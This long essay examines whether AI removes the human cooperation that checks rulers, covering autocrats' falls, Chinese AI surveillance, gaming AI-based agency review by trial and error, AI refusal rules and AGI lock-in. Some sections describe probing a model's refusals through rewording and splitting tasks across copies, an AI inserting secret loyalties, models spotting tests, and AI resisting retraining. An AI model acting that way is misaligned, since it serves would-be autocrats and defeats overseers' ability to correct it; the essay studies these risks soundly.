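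Some politicians want to take the decision away from companies. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid AI far beyond human ability, pause advanced development and create a Cabinet-level agency. Common Dreams reports that demands for a pause grew in November after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Will Fithian, the statistician who re-analysed METR's data, replied that Wang had not offered to slow down at Meta or asked the government to make him. Fithian found that AI's early gains were easier than they looked, but he still wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international agreement with China.

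Opponents of a pause answer that China might develop superintelligence first, and that a pause would delay new medicines. Others think the danger comes from people who already use AI for surveillance and control, whom a ban on future systems would not stop. Governments enforcing a pause would need a reliable way to detect secret training, and officials would need to know what evidence should end the pause. Without that knowledge, a temporary measure could last for years because nobody was willing to take responsibility for lifting it. The EU's experience with its technical standards suggests that extra time won't produce this knowledge unless somebody pays for the work.

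### What would settle the question

The delay in noticing is the easiest to measure. For every serious incident, companies could publish the dates when it happened, when they discovered it and when they told the people affected. If the delays shrank to days while the number of agents grew, institutions would be keeping up on this step. But if a year of records showed delays like those in the Medicare case, no legislative reform would make up for them.

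Resolving the dispute over AI's pace requires figures that companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided between staff and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. An independent body could publish these figures for the whole industry, so no company would have to reveal its own to rivals. A sustained rise in research productivity above their 15% threshold would be a strong reason to slow AI down. If the rise stayed near 9% as models improved, the case for relying on faster institutions would be stronger.

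Testing Rost's hypothesis requires an experiment in which the institution stays the same and the AI changes. Researchers could plant hidden faults in a series of increasingly capable models and give each model to the same evaluators, with the same access and time. If the detection rate fell with each new model, that would show that overseers were losing the ability to judge the models, however well their institution worked. If the rate recovered when the evaluators received more staff or better tools, money could solve the problem.

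Enforcement will take longer to judge. The Commission can now fine the providers of general-purpose models, but nobody yet knows whether it can prove a violation before the company has replaced the model. The duties for high-risk systems will provide another test in December 2027, unless legislators postpone them again.

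## Does holding power still require other people's cooperation?

A regulator can fine an AI company only if officials issue the order and courts uphold it, and a president can defy the courts only if somebody carries out his instructions. People who fear AI-enabled coups argue that rulers have fallen when the people they relied on stopped cooperating, and predict that AI will do those people's work. Good evidence supports the historical claim, though the cooperation that mattered most has usually been that of the ruler's colleagues, not the public.

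### How autocrats lose office

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, recorded how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left through an election, a ruling body's vote or a hereditary succession, to focus on leaders who probably went unwillingly. Of the remaining 316, he could establish how 303 lost power. Insiders (members of the leader's own circle, government or security forces) removed 205 of these, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16.

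Crowds and insiders often need each other, so these categories overlap. In Romania in 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally that his own government had called. He ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests then spread across the country, and they succeeded because the army refused to go on using force for him. Within three days he was under arrest.

Insiders don't always keep a leader in check. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so the allies' only deterrent is the threat to overthrow him. A rebellion might fail, so they have a reason to tolerate a small power grab. After several such grabs, he may be too strong to remove. Svolik calls a ruler a contested autocrat if his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat if they no longer can. He expects established autocrats to be rare but to keep appearing.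 Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached this position, and none of them lost power to his inner circle.

AI could make established autocrats more common in two ways. Software that reads officials' messages could warn a dictator of a plot, which would make rebellion riskier and lead his allies to tolerate larger grabs for power. AI could also replace the allies. Surveillance software needs far less advanced AI than a robot army, so rulers may become safer from their allies long before they can govern without them. But someone has to run the surveillance system, and that person would be well placed to plot against the ruler.

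Svolik's figures cannot show what would happen to a ruler with a robot army, because every leader he counted needed human soldiers. They also cover only leaders who fell, so they don't give the yearly chance that insiders will remove a leader. The public also gains little when a plot succeeds. In Tunisia, for example, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed the president in 1987 and held power himself until an uprising in 2011.

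### When protest works

Protest succeeds more often than Svolik's figures might suggest. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that sought to overthrow a national leader or win territorial independence. Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they achieved their goal within a year of their peak. Protest can work half the time and still account for few of the leaders' falls that Svolik studied if people seldom try it.

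Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* attributes much of civil resistance's success to defections. Large unarmed movements draw on many parts of society, which gives them more ways to win over the people a government relies on. In 2000, Serbian security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners began to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and it closed all but three crossings. If machines had staffed the hospitals, the government would have had much less reason to give way.

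As many as 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded over the same period. The decline in nonviolent success began before governments had anything like today's AI. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have become better at dividing movements, but puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers came to rely on marches, which disrupt an economy less than strikes do, and on social media, which the police can watch. More than half of nonviolent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

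These explanations are hard to separate, because governments infiltrate movements to provoke violence and use online surveillance to single out dissidents. Some of the changes Chenoweth finds in the movements may therefore result from better repression. If so, AI will probably make protest even harder, because it makes surveillance cheaper.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measures whether AI surveillance reduces unrest. It links 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

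Simply comparing places with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. The researchers got around this problem by using weather that makes local unrest more likely when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. If police AI works, such weather should increase unrest less in places where police have already bought a lot of it.

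They found that an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, in an area's stock of police AI cut the effect of this weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Police also chose how much AI to buy, so areas that bought more may differ in other ways that affect unrest.

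Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs. AI had apparently begun to replace some of the patrol officers who might have refused an order. The purchases also helped pay for better tools of repression. Companies that won a first police contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, and they became three times as likely to start exporting.

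The unrest in the study was mostly local, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition deters people who fear arrest after a protest, but it may do little once a crowd is too large to arrest or the police have changed sides. Still, if the size of a movement matters as much as Chenoweth thinks, a government that keeps protests small may never have to test whether its soldiers would obey an order to shoot protesters.

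Schneier (2025), in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, cites a report on China's rapid expansion of AI for political control between 2023 and 2025, but wider use doesn't establish that it works. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that AI's effects depend on existing institutions and the strength of civil society, so autocracies do not simply gain from it. Surveillance might also provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, examined this in China with two survey experiments on more than 2,000 people. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places, and studied how people's awareness of the state's aims affected their reactions. Such surveys are useful, but people living under surveillance have a reason to hide their objections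 to it.

None of this research covers a government whose AI could do the work of its police. Facial recognition changes how many people dare to protest, but much stronger AI could also affect whether any officers are in a position to refuse orders.

### Taking power by approved steps

A new government may not need to confront protesters or soldiers if it can consolidate power through decisions that each pass official review. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that well-meant safeguards on government AI could make this easier.

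A language model's answers are uncertain, and public decisions need reasons that a court can examine. An agency that uses one therefore adds fixed criteria, standard forms of justification and records. This system either approves a proposed action or flags it to be delayed, revised or blocked. The system is valuable under an honest government because anyone who openly breaks the rules leaves evidence.

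Suppose the next government wants to turn a regulator against its political opponents. In a traditional agency, it would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and give consistent excuses, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. With AI review, an appointee can submit a justification, see why the system flags it, and revise it until it passes. The appointee can then reuse the wording in hundreds of cases. Peterson calls the boundary between what the system passes and what it flags the "alignment surface", and worries that insiders can learn where it lies.

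They would look for weaknesses among actions whose legality is disputed. To succeed, they need at least one action that passes review, weakens a check on the government and survives legal challenge for long enough to matter. Let ρ be the chance that a single attempt passes and could do this damage, and ψ the chance that it then survives. If the agency makes routine decisions at N points and insiders can make M attempts at each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

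1 − (1 − ρψ)^(MN)

With invented values of 1% for ρ, 50% for ψ, and 20 attempts at each of 10 decision points, the result is about 63%. Allowing the agency only five attempts at each point would reduce it to 22%. With all 20 attempts, but courts fast enough that only 10% of harmful actions survived, it would be 18%. Peterson also recommends separating the people who test proposals from those who carry them out, which would lower ρ by making it harder to act on what insiders learn.

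An agency that uses AI widely has to standardise its review. For example, an agency might decide a million cases a year and have enough staff to check 50,000. If AI handles 100,000 cases, staff can check half of them. If AI handles all the cases, staff can check only one in 20, so the system must apply fixed rules to most of the doubtful cases. This makes the system more predictable for both honest and dishonest users.

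At first, more standardisation makes a democracy safer because it exposes open abuse. Once most open abuse is too risky to attempt, further standardisation prevents little more of it but still helps insiders who want to stay within the rules. The invented figures below, based on the simpler version of Peterson's model, show the chance that a would-be autocrat who has won office succeeds by each route.

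| Standardisation of review | Open abuse succeeds | Approved steps succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half | 20% | 22% | 38% |
| Full | 15% | 39% | 48% |

The danger may outlast whatever led the government to adopt AI. A budget crisis might push an agency from half to full standardisation. When the crisis ends, a democratic government may want to reverse the change, but rebuilding the system is expensive and each further repair brings less benefit, so Peterson expects such governments to stop partway. The minister in the invented benefits office faced a similar difficulty, but here the software might be working perfectly.

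The model is not based on data, and some of its main results follow closely from its assumptions. Peterson assumes that more standardised review makes insiders' attempts more likely to succeed. He also assumes that the benefits of standardisation diminish, and that clearer rules don't remove disputed cases fast enough to offset the danger. He shows in an appendix that the effect can disappear if this last assumption is false. A legislature that settled the hardest questions in advance might therefore be able to standardise review safely until new questions arose.

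The formula also treats decision points as independent. Peterson thinks this understates the danger, because agencies share software and a trick that works in one may work in others. Shared software does make a successful attack more damaging, but it can also make one less likely, since a trick that fails in the first agency will probably fail in the rest.

His remedy is to keep the records that outsiders need while limiting how much insiders can learn by trial and error. This is difficult because citizens also benefit from predictable rules. A claimant who knows why the benefits office refused her can correct her application, but an official with bad intentions can use the same kind of explanation to revise a rejected policy until it is approved. The office could explain every decision to the person it affects but log and limit officials' repeated attempts to get a policy approved. It should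 look most closely at approvals that follow many rejected drafts.

### Who can remove whom at an AI company

The directors and executives of AI companies may decide which orders their systems refuse, so it matters who can dismiss them. OpenAI's staff were able to help reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 because the company could not quickly replace them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

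A leader who needs other people's cooperation is answerable to those people, who may not want what the public wants. If AI had been able to do most of OpenAI's research, the board could have held out against the staff. But a chief executive with such AI could ignore employees who objected to something dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on whether the board or the chief executive controls the AI during a dispute.

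In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. But at the outset, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, so most of the people who could remove the corporation's directors were those directors themselves.

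In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company but gain the right over time to elect a majority of its board. An elite perpetuates itself by choosing its own successors and controlling how it can be removed. The trustees do the first but not fully the second, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but it also lets investors override trustees they find inconvenient. The arrangement would be tested, as OpenAI's was, if directors chosen by the trust tried to dismiss a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep.

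Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares with ten votes each, which give him around 60% of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. The other shareholders cannot outvote him even if they all agree, so one of the main checks on him from inside Meta is that the company would suffer if enough employees left. Replacing human researchers with AI would weaken that check.

In July 2026, AI company employees also tried to influence the industry as a whole by signing a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its effect is hard to tell. OpenAI paused some training that summer, and in September Amodei called for slower development under almost the same title, but the Hugging Face attack had given both companies a strong reason to act anyway. A letter gives staff leverage if the company would struggle without the signatories. At Anthropic, where Claude already "leads" about a quarter of AI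 research by the company's own measure, that leverage may be shrinking even though people still supervise the work.

### AI that refuses

If rulers no longer need people who can refuse, perhaps AI could refuse instead. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it is being gained through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether those seeking it are acting openly. The constitution also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy.

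In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) rely more on existing law. They argue that AI agents in important posts, particularly in government, should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their users but indifferent to the law. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, so that both the agent and its user would be bound to obey the law.

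The law has the advantage that legislators and judges wrote it in public, whereas a company's idea of legitimacy is its own. But a leader who controls the legislature can make his next step legal, and some dangerous requests may already be lawful. In one scenario from Forethought, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers object that these would harm productivity. The system later agrees to insert a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI systems, because no law forbids it. Anthropic's broader standard might prevent this, though it leaves more to the model's judgement.

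AI refusals are also likely to be more correlated than human ones. If each of 100 soldiers has an independent 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, there is a 99% chance that at least one will refuse. If 100 robots run identical software and get the same order in the same circumstances, they will probably all refuse or all obey. A robot army could therefore stop a coup that a human army would have allowed, or carry one out without a single refusal, depending on how well its model was trained.

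Peterson's argument applies to these refusals too. If an AI system refuses some orders and accepts others, a patient user can try different wordings to learn which ones it accepts. A human officer who heard the same illegal order in 40 wordings would realise what the president wanted, but a model that starts each conversation afresh might not detect the pattern. The president could also divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a separate copy. To detect this, the system would need a shared memory of officials' requests, and whoever could read that memory would have a powerful surveillance tool.

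### Who may rewrite the refusal

Anthropic can change Claude's constitution and train a new model on it. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. If Anthropic's leaders wanted a model that would help them seize power, Claude could refuse to help build it, but it should not secretly prevent them from building it another way.

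Anthropic has a good reason for this limit. Training is imperfect, and if a model resisted correction whenever it judged its overseers illegitimate, nobody could correct it when that judgement was wrong. The model would itself hold power that nobody could take back. But a model that always accepts retraining can protect the public from its owner only until the owner retrains it. No instruction to the model can remove this dilemma, so the protection has to come from limits on the people who retrain it.

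The engineers needed to remove Claude's objections could still refuse. If the work took 40 engineers and three weeks (these figures are invented), a plot would need all 40 to cooperate, and one of them might expose it. Forethought wants AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone evade security, which would stop a leader from simply replacing the engineers with AI. But a leader with access to an older or less restricted model might use that instead. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully follow it.

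A legislature could require companies to register the rules for when any AI used by the army or police refuses orders, which would make those rules harder to change in secret. No change would take effect until an outside body had approved it, and auditors would check that the registered model was the one in use. An elected government could still change the rules, since permanent ones might entrench a mistake, but it would have to do so in public and before it needed the machines to obey. The auditors would need to be people whom the government could not quickly dismiss or replace with AI.

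### What would settle the question

Researchers could extend Svolik's records past 2008 and check whether insiders remove leaders at a lower annual rate in countries where the security services use more AI. They would need to account for the fact that rulers who fear a plot probably buy more surveillance, just as Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest. Even with a good study, they would learn little about robot soldiers until some country has them. A more useful warning sign would be the number of human officers who could stop an attack on parliament by refusing to act, and legislators could ask their armed forces for that number now.

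Researchers could test Peterson's main assumption by setting up a mock agency and asking former officials to get harmful but arguably lawful policies through its review. Some officials would face a highly standard system and others a looser one, with the same law and the same number of attempts. If the standard system let through no more harmful policies than the looser one, there would be little reason to fear it. If it let through many more, the researchers could test whether withholding feedback from the officials solved the problem or only slowed them down.

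To test whether an AI model's refusals can replace human refusal, independent testers should pose as presidents, generals and chief executives, with weeks to rephrase requests and divide them among copies of the model. Recording that it refuses a single request to help with a coup isn't enough. AI companies should also run a supervised drill in which an executive orders staff to remove the model's refusals. Auditors would record how many people had to agree, how long it took and whether anyone outside the company found out. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose who elects its directors and who can change its charter, which helps show who legally controls it. Those disclosures won't show whether the company could keep training models after most of its researchers had walked out.

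## Could control be made permanent?

A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation could still die, lose a war or fail to foresee an invention that strengthened his enemies. No government has escaped such dangers forever, but in *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say they think this history is weaker evidence against permanent control than it seems. They describe four things that have brought governments down and argue that AGI could help to end all four. They claim only that someone could build an institution that lasted for millions of years, and say little about how likely anyone is to try.

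### Why governments have not lasted

Foreign enemies are the most familiar danger to a regime. Other countries defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a country without fighting. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government then rearmed.

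AGI would not by itself remove the threat from foreign enemies, but that threat would end if the world had a single government or if one country became too strong for any other to threaten. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AGI might bring this about by turning a small lead in technology into a decisive one. He also considers a world of several powers in which defence is so much easier than attack that none can conquer another. Several regimes could then last indefinitely.

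Ageing is the second danger to permanent control, since a dead leader's successor may want something different, and so may each new generation of citizens. AGI could speed up medical research until people no longer aged. AI systems don't age, and their owners can restore them from a copy after an accident. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into software, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with duplicates of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. The risk seems especially high with Stalin, who saw rivals everywhere. The essay says that AI designed for the purpose would probably be easier to control than copies of people.

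New technology has also changed what people value and who holds power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, while printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if people eventually invented everything important. But AGI would probably cause a burst of invention first, so a regime would have to survive the most disruptive period in history before invention slowed. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a coalition with overwhelming power and unlimited loyal AI could still survive almost any invention, because no new device would help a powerless group enough to overtake it.

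The last danger to the regime is rebellion. If loyal AI replaced the regime's human supporters, rebels could no longer win them over and would have to defeat the regime by force. Surveillance and superior strength could prevent that. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour, so having an AI watch one person day and night would have cost around $88,000 a year. No government could have afforded that for everyone. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. At that rate, the annual cost per person would fall to between about $300 and $15,000 after ten years.

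A dominant regime might not need to watch everybody closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. It might also need to suppress any ideas that could weaken its AI's loyalty. Finnveden and his co-authors are least sure about computer security, because one successful hack in a centralised world might do worldwide damage that a decentralised world would avoid. MacAskill adds that a ruler who could choose the preferences of future people or AI systems might hardly need surveillance, since he could create subjects who approved of him.

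Ageing is the only one of these dangers that could disappear without somebody first gaining a great deal of power over everyone else. The argument that control could be made permanent therefore depends as much on politics as on what AI can do.

### A constitution enforced by AI

MacAskill imagines a government that already dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then makes every military and police machine obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputed cases, and stop anyone from building machines that don't do the same. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. After the working systems have been learning for years, it starts up an original copy to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison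 and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

A regime could use an AGI to preserve its founders' intentions, because a written text leaves too much out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and remember their reasons as well as their answers. The founders might also preserve copies of their own minds, if that becomes possible.

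Keeping the stored data intact is the easy part. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong between inspections, and that copies fail independently. A system that keeps three copies and goes with the majority makes a mistake only when at least two are wrong, about once in 3,400 inspections. With five copies the rate is about once in 100,000, and with seven about once in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies cuts errors about thirtyfold, because one more copy has to fail at the same time, so errors fall exponentially as copies are added. Engineers already know more efficient methods than simple copying.

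Errors could also build up during long calculations, but the remedy is similar. The system can do each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. If a calculation has w steps, the corrected version needs a number of steps proportional to w × log w. A trillion-step calculation therefore needs only twice as much correction per step as a million-step one.

This arithmetic fails if one event damages many copies at once, as a fire in a data centre would. The regime could spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost. Only a global disaster or deliberate sabotage would then be a threat. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the risk that natural disasters destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation this century. With nuclear power or enough stored energy, AI could survive some disasters that people could not, such as an asteroid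 impact that blocked out the sun for years.

### Why values are harder to preserve than data

Error correction ensures that a computer runs the same program on the same data. It doesn't prevent an AI's goals from changing while the program runs correctly. An AI that governs a country has to keep learning about it, and what it learns may change its goals. An AI whose goals were separate from the rest of its thinking might avoid this. But people's values seem to be spread across their habits, intuitions and ways of reasoning, and nobody knows whether AGI will be different.

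Voting among copies helps much less here, because it removes random drift but not drift that the copies share. If seven copies of an AI read the same persuasive argument, all seven may accept it, just as identical robot soldiers might all obey an illegal order.

Restarting an original copy of the AI is a better protection, since it has had no time to drift. But it must learn enough about the present to judge a new case, and the briefing could influence it. Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and in the year 2400 people learn to copy their minds. The enforcing AI restarts a hundred original copies to judge whether a copied mind may vote, which none of them has considered before. Most of those who first hear about a billionaire with a million copies of himself say no, while most of those who first hear from a copy who has lived her own life for thirty years say yes. Their data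 are undamaged and they are all loyal to the founders, but they can still disagree because the founders never settled the question.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest briefing many judges in different ways, then letting them debate the answer and advise on how to brief the next group. A judge that knew less could also check whether the reasoning of one that knew more broke a rule that neither would originally have given up. If the judges still disagreed, the institution could choose a cautious compromise and avoid the topic in future. Values would be easiest to preserve in a society where almost nothing else changed, so a regime that feared drift enough could forbid philosophy, or halt all technological progress to keep new questions from arising.

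The regime could also test its working systems often and reset them before they had learned too much. Rost noted that some of today's most advanced models can tell when people are testing them. The essay proposes using testers at least as capable as the system they test, because they would know what clues might reveal the test. Even so, an AI might behave well until it saw something that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The regime would then have to supervise it closely or read its intentions from its internal workings. Such tools don't exist yet, but according to the essay, they are more likely than not to become good enough for an institution willing to pay for them.

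Repeatedly resetting AI minds might be terribly cruel if they can suffer. The essay acknowledges this but doesn't try to resolve the issue, partly because it is also about what an unscrupulous ruler could do.

### How sure the essay is

Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storing information and suppressing rivals solid. They are less certain that AI would keep the goals its creators intended. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of complete stability, but they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

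*AGI and Lock-In* expresses the most confidence that lasting stability is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate and still survive. Over trillions of years, a civilisation would have to leave the solar system and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, the paper judges that stability on that timescale is more likely than not to be possible, and says its arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These are estimates of whether people who had AGI and wanted such a society could create it, not forecasts that they will.

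Permanent control depends heavily on two conditions, the first of which is that somebody solves the alignment problem. The essay argues that a permanent regime needs only a solution to an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and its values would need only to be close to its creators'. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it would have no competitors. But a group still trying to become dominant would have competitors, and might have to rely on AI that it had aligned in a hurry. The essay predicts that a failure of alignment would end with misaligned AI in charge, so everyone else would gain little from it. The essay doesn't discuss whether such AI could keep power permanently.

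The second condition is dominance. The essay's main claim assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and enable it to defend itself. The essay treats disagreement between powers as a much bigger obstacle than cost.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not have to meet all these conditions at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a new world government who can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders could begin this process before anyone knew how to make an AI-enforced constitution.

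He concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. He thinks it is possible that the American founders already passed it. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds its AI institutions around the liberal values in its Constitution, some decisions from the 1780s might shape the very distant future.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If leaders face a 10% risk in every period, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods (0.9¹⁰), like the leader who faced ten renewal votes, and that chance approaches zero as the number of periods grows. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of staying in power never falls below about 81%. The following invented cases all begin with a 10% risk.

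| Risk of losing power | Survive 10 periods | Survive 1,000 periods | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%...) | 74% | 47% | 0% |
| Halves each period | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Halves until it reaches 0.1%, then stays there | 81% | 30% | 0% |

Leaders keep some chance of ruling forever only if all their future risks add up to a finite total. The halving risks add up to 20%. The risks in the second row also shrink forever, but their sum grows without limit, so the regime eventually falls. In the last row, a tiny risk that never goes away is enough to bring the regime down. An undiscovered weakness shared by all its AI systems might pose such a risk.

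Longer periods don't guarantee permanence either, though they can make a regime last so long that its subjects would hardly notice the difference. Suppose the periods last 10, 20 and 40 years and go on doubling, but the risk of losing control in each stays at 10%. Leaders would have a 35% chance of keeping control through the tenth period, which ends after 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of keeping it through the twentieth, which ends after more than 10 million.

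Past dictators offer a rough comparison. Anders Sandberg, who studied records of political leaders while at Oxford, says dictators face a high risk of losing power in their early years. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, stays fairly low, and then slowly rises, partly because they age. AI might prevent some of the later rise. But MacAskill's argument requires the risk to keep falling, and there is little sign of that among human dictators.

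If the leaders' risk of losing power halves each period, more than three-quarters of their chance of ever losing it comes in the first two periods. A regime's opponents would therefore do best to act early, while the leaders still seem replaceable.

### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, Hanson argues that even if AIs never die, this guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Until recently, scientists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

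These examples have reasonable answers. Nations change partly because their citizens die and their rivals threaten them, and a dominant AI regime would have ended both the deaths and the threats. Software often rots because the systems around it change, and a regime could stop those changes. But these answers assume that the regime has already defeated its competitors, and Hanson's deeper doubt is whether any single power will. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems remotely capable of producing such a power. In that scenario, a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, which Hanson considers unlikely. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill instead expects a country or an alliance to pull ahead, but this also relies on AI progress speeding up further AI progress, and the evidence for that remains tentative.

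Hanson also objects to MacAskill's proposed remedies. MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", a stable period of perhaps many centuries in which people would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. It also suggested international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous. MacAskill acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to make some institutions permanent to avoid locking in something worse. Hanson replies that a power strong enough to limit competition between countries, or to prevent irreversible changes during the debate, could fix its own values forever. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. He also suspects that many people like the idea because they fear their own values would lose in open competition.

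This is a serious objection to any single guardian, but it has less force against the sunset clauses MacAskill now recommends. Somebody would still have to enforce those clauses. Hanson's alternative is also dangerous, because competition could reward values that hardly anyone would choose, as people who fear a gradual drift of power to AI have argued.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, agrees with Hanson about where the argument is weakest. His *Weak point in "most important century"* considers a world of "digital people", minds that run as software. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the change caused by ageing, natural disasters and the difficulty of controlling a large population, but would not obviously stop one society from attacking another. Competition might end if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of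 several centuries' lead, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. He calls his treatment of the subject underdeveloped and says he is "far from confident" in it.

Karnofsky also describes how continued competition could make the future predictable. Military rivalry might favour extremely aggressive and hard-working beings, until most of the galaxy belonged to beings that did little but pursue resources. Nobody would be in overall charge and rulers might fall every year, but an observer could roughly predict what the winners would be like. Lock-in, in the predictive sense, does not require a permanent ruler, so preventing a dictatorship would not be enough to keep the future open. He thinks people might have to protect diversity deliberately, which again raises Hanson's question of who would have the power to do it.

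### What happens when dictators die

Caplan thinks the deaths of leaders have done much to limit tyranny. In extracts from his work on totalitarianism published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan's explanation, in another Econlib post, is that revolutions bring bloodthirsty, risk-taking believers to power, but a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who eventually replace them.

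A totalitarian regime that wants to avoid this must choose its successors carefully and keep them loyal. Caplan argues that foreign competition makes that difficult. To keep up with richer and freer countries, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about them, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no such countries to keep up with, which is why he fears one. He thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if Stalin had not aged.

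Sandberg disagrees. He used a statistical model of past leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they didn't age, and found that their reigns, which average around 12 years, would be only about four years longer on average. Most dictators lose power to the people around them before old age becomes a problem.

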